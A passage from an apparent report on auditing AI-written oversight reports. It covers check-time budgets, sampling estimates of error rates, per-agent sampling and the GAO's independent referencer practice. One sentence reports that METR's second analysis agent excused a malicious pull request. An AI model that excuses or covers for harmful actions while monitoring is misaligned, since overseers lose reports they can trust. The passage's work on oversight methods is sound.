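|---|---|---|---|
| Check all high-stakes claims | 500 | 10 | 83 |
| Check a random sample of the other 9,500 | 300 | 3 | 15 |
| Follow up errors and read random parts of the transcripts | | | 22 |
| Total | | | 120 |

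If all 300 sampled claims are sound and the checkers miss nothing, the error rate among the 9,500 is probably below 1 per cent, which could still mean up to 95 wrong claims. If three of the 300 are wrong, the best estimate is about 95 wrong claims, but there could plausibly be as many as about 245. The overseer would then have to decide whether errors at that rate could affect the conclusions, and look at what the three have in common. If all three came from the same analysis agent, for example, that agent's whole section would need a closer check.

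One careless analysis agent among ten could get half of its claims wrong while the overall error rate stayed near 5 per cent, so it may be better to sample each agent's work separately. Taking 59 claims from each of ten agents would require 590 checks, or about 30 hours.

The last task in the table needs separate time because checking a sample of claims can't reveal what the report left out. It is also the easiest task to skip when the other checks run late.

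### A precedent from government auditing

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checks its reports in a similar way without AI. Before GAO publishes a report, the audit team notes beside each statement of fact in the draft which document in its files supports it. An experienced colleague who did not work on the audit, called a referencer, then compares the statements with the documents. The referencer checks facts, figures and dates, whether the evidence is adequate for the findings, and whether the conclusions follow from those findings. GAO's auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, describe this process as one way to make audit reports accurate.

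The index does the same job as citations in an oversight report, and it saves the referencer from searching the files. The referencer's independence is just as important. Somebody who helped write the report already believes its account and may interpret the evidence to fit it, as METR's second analysis agent did when it excused the malicious pull request. The closest equivalent for an oversight report is a person who has access to the original transcripts and did not run the analysis agents or draft the conclusions.

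GAO can check every fact because its reports are short enough. A fifty-page report with ten indexed facts a page has 500 facts, and a referencer who spent three minutes on each would need about 25 hours. An overseer who wants a person to check every claim could therefore limit the main report to about fifty pages and keep the analysis agents' longer write-ups as supporting documents, to be checked by random sampling.
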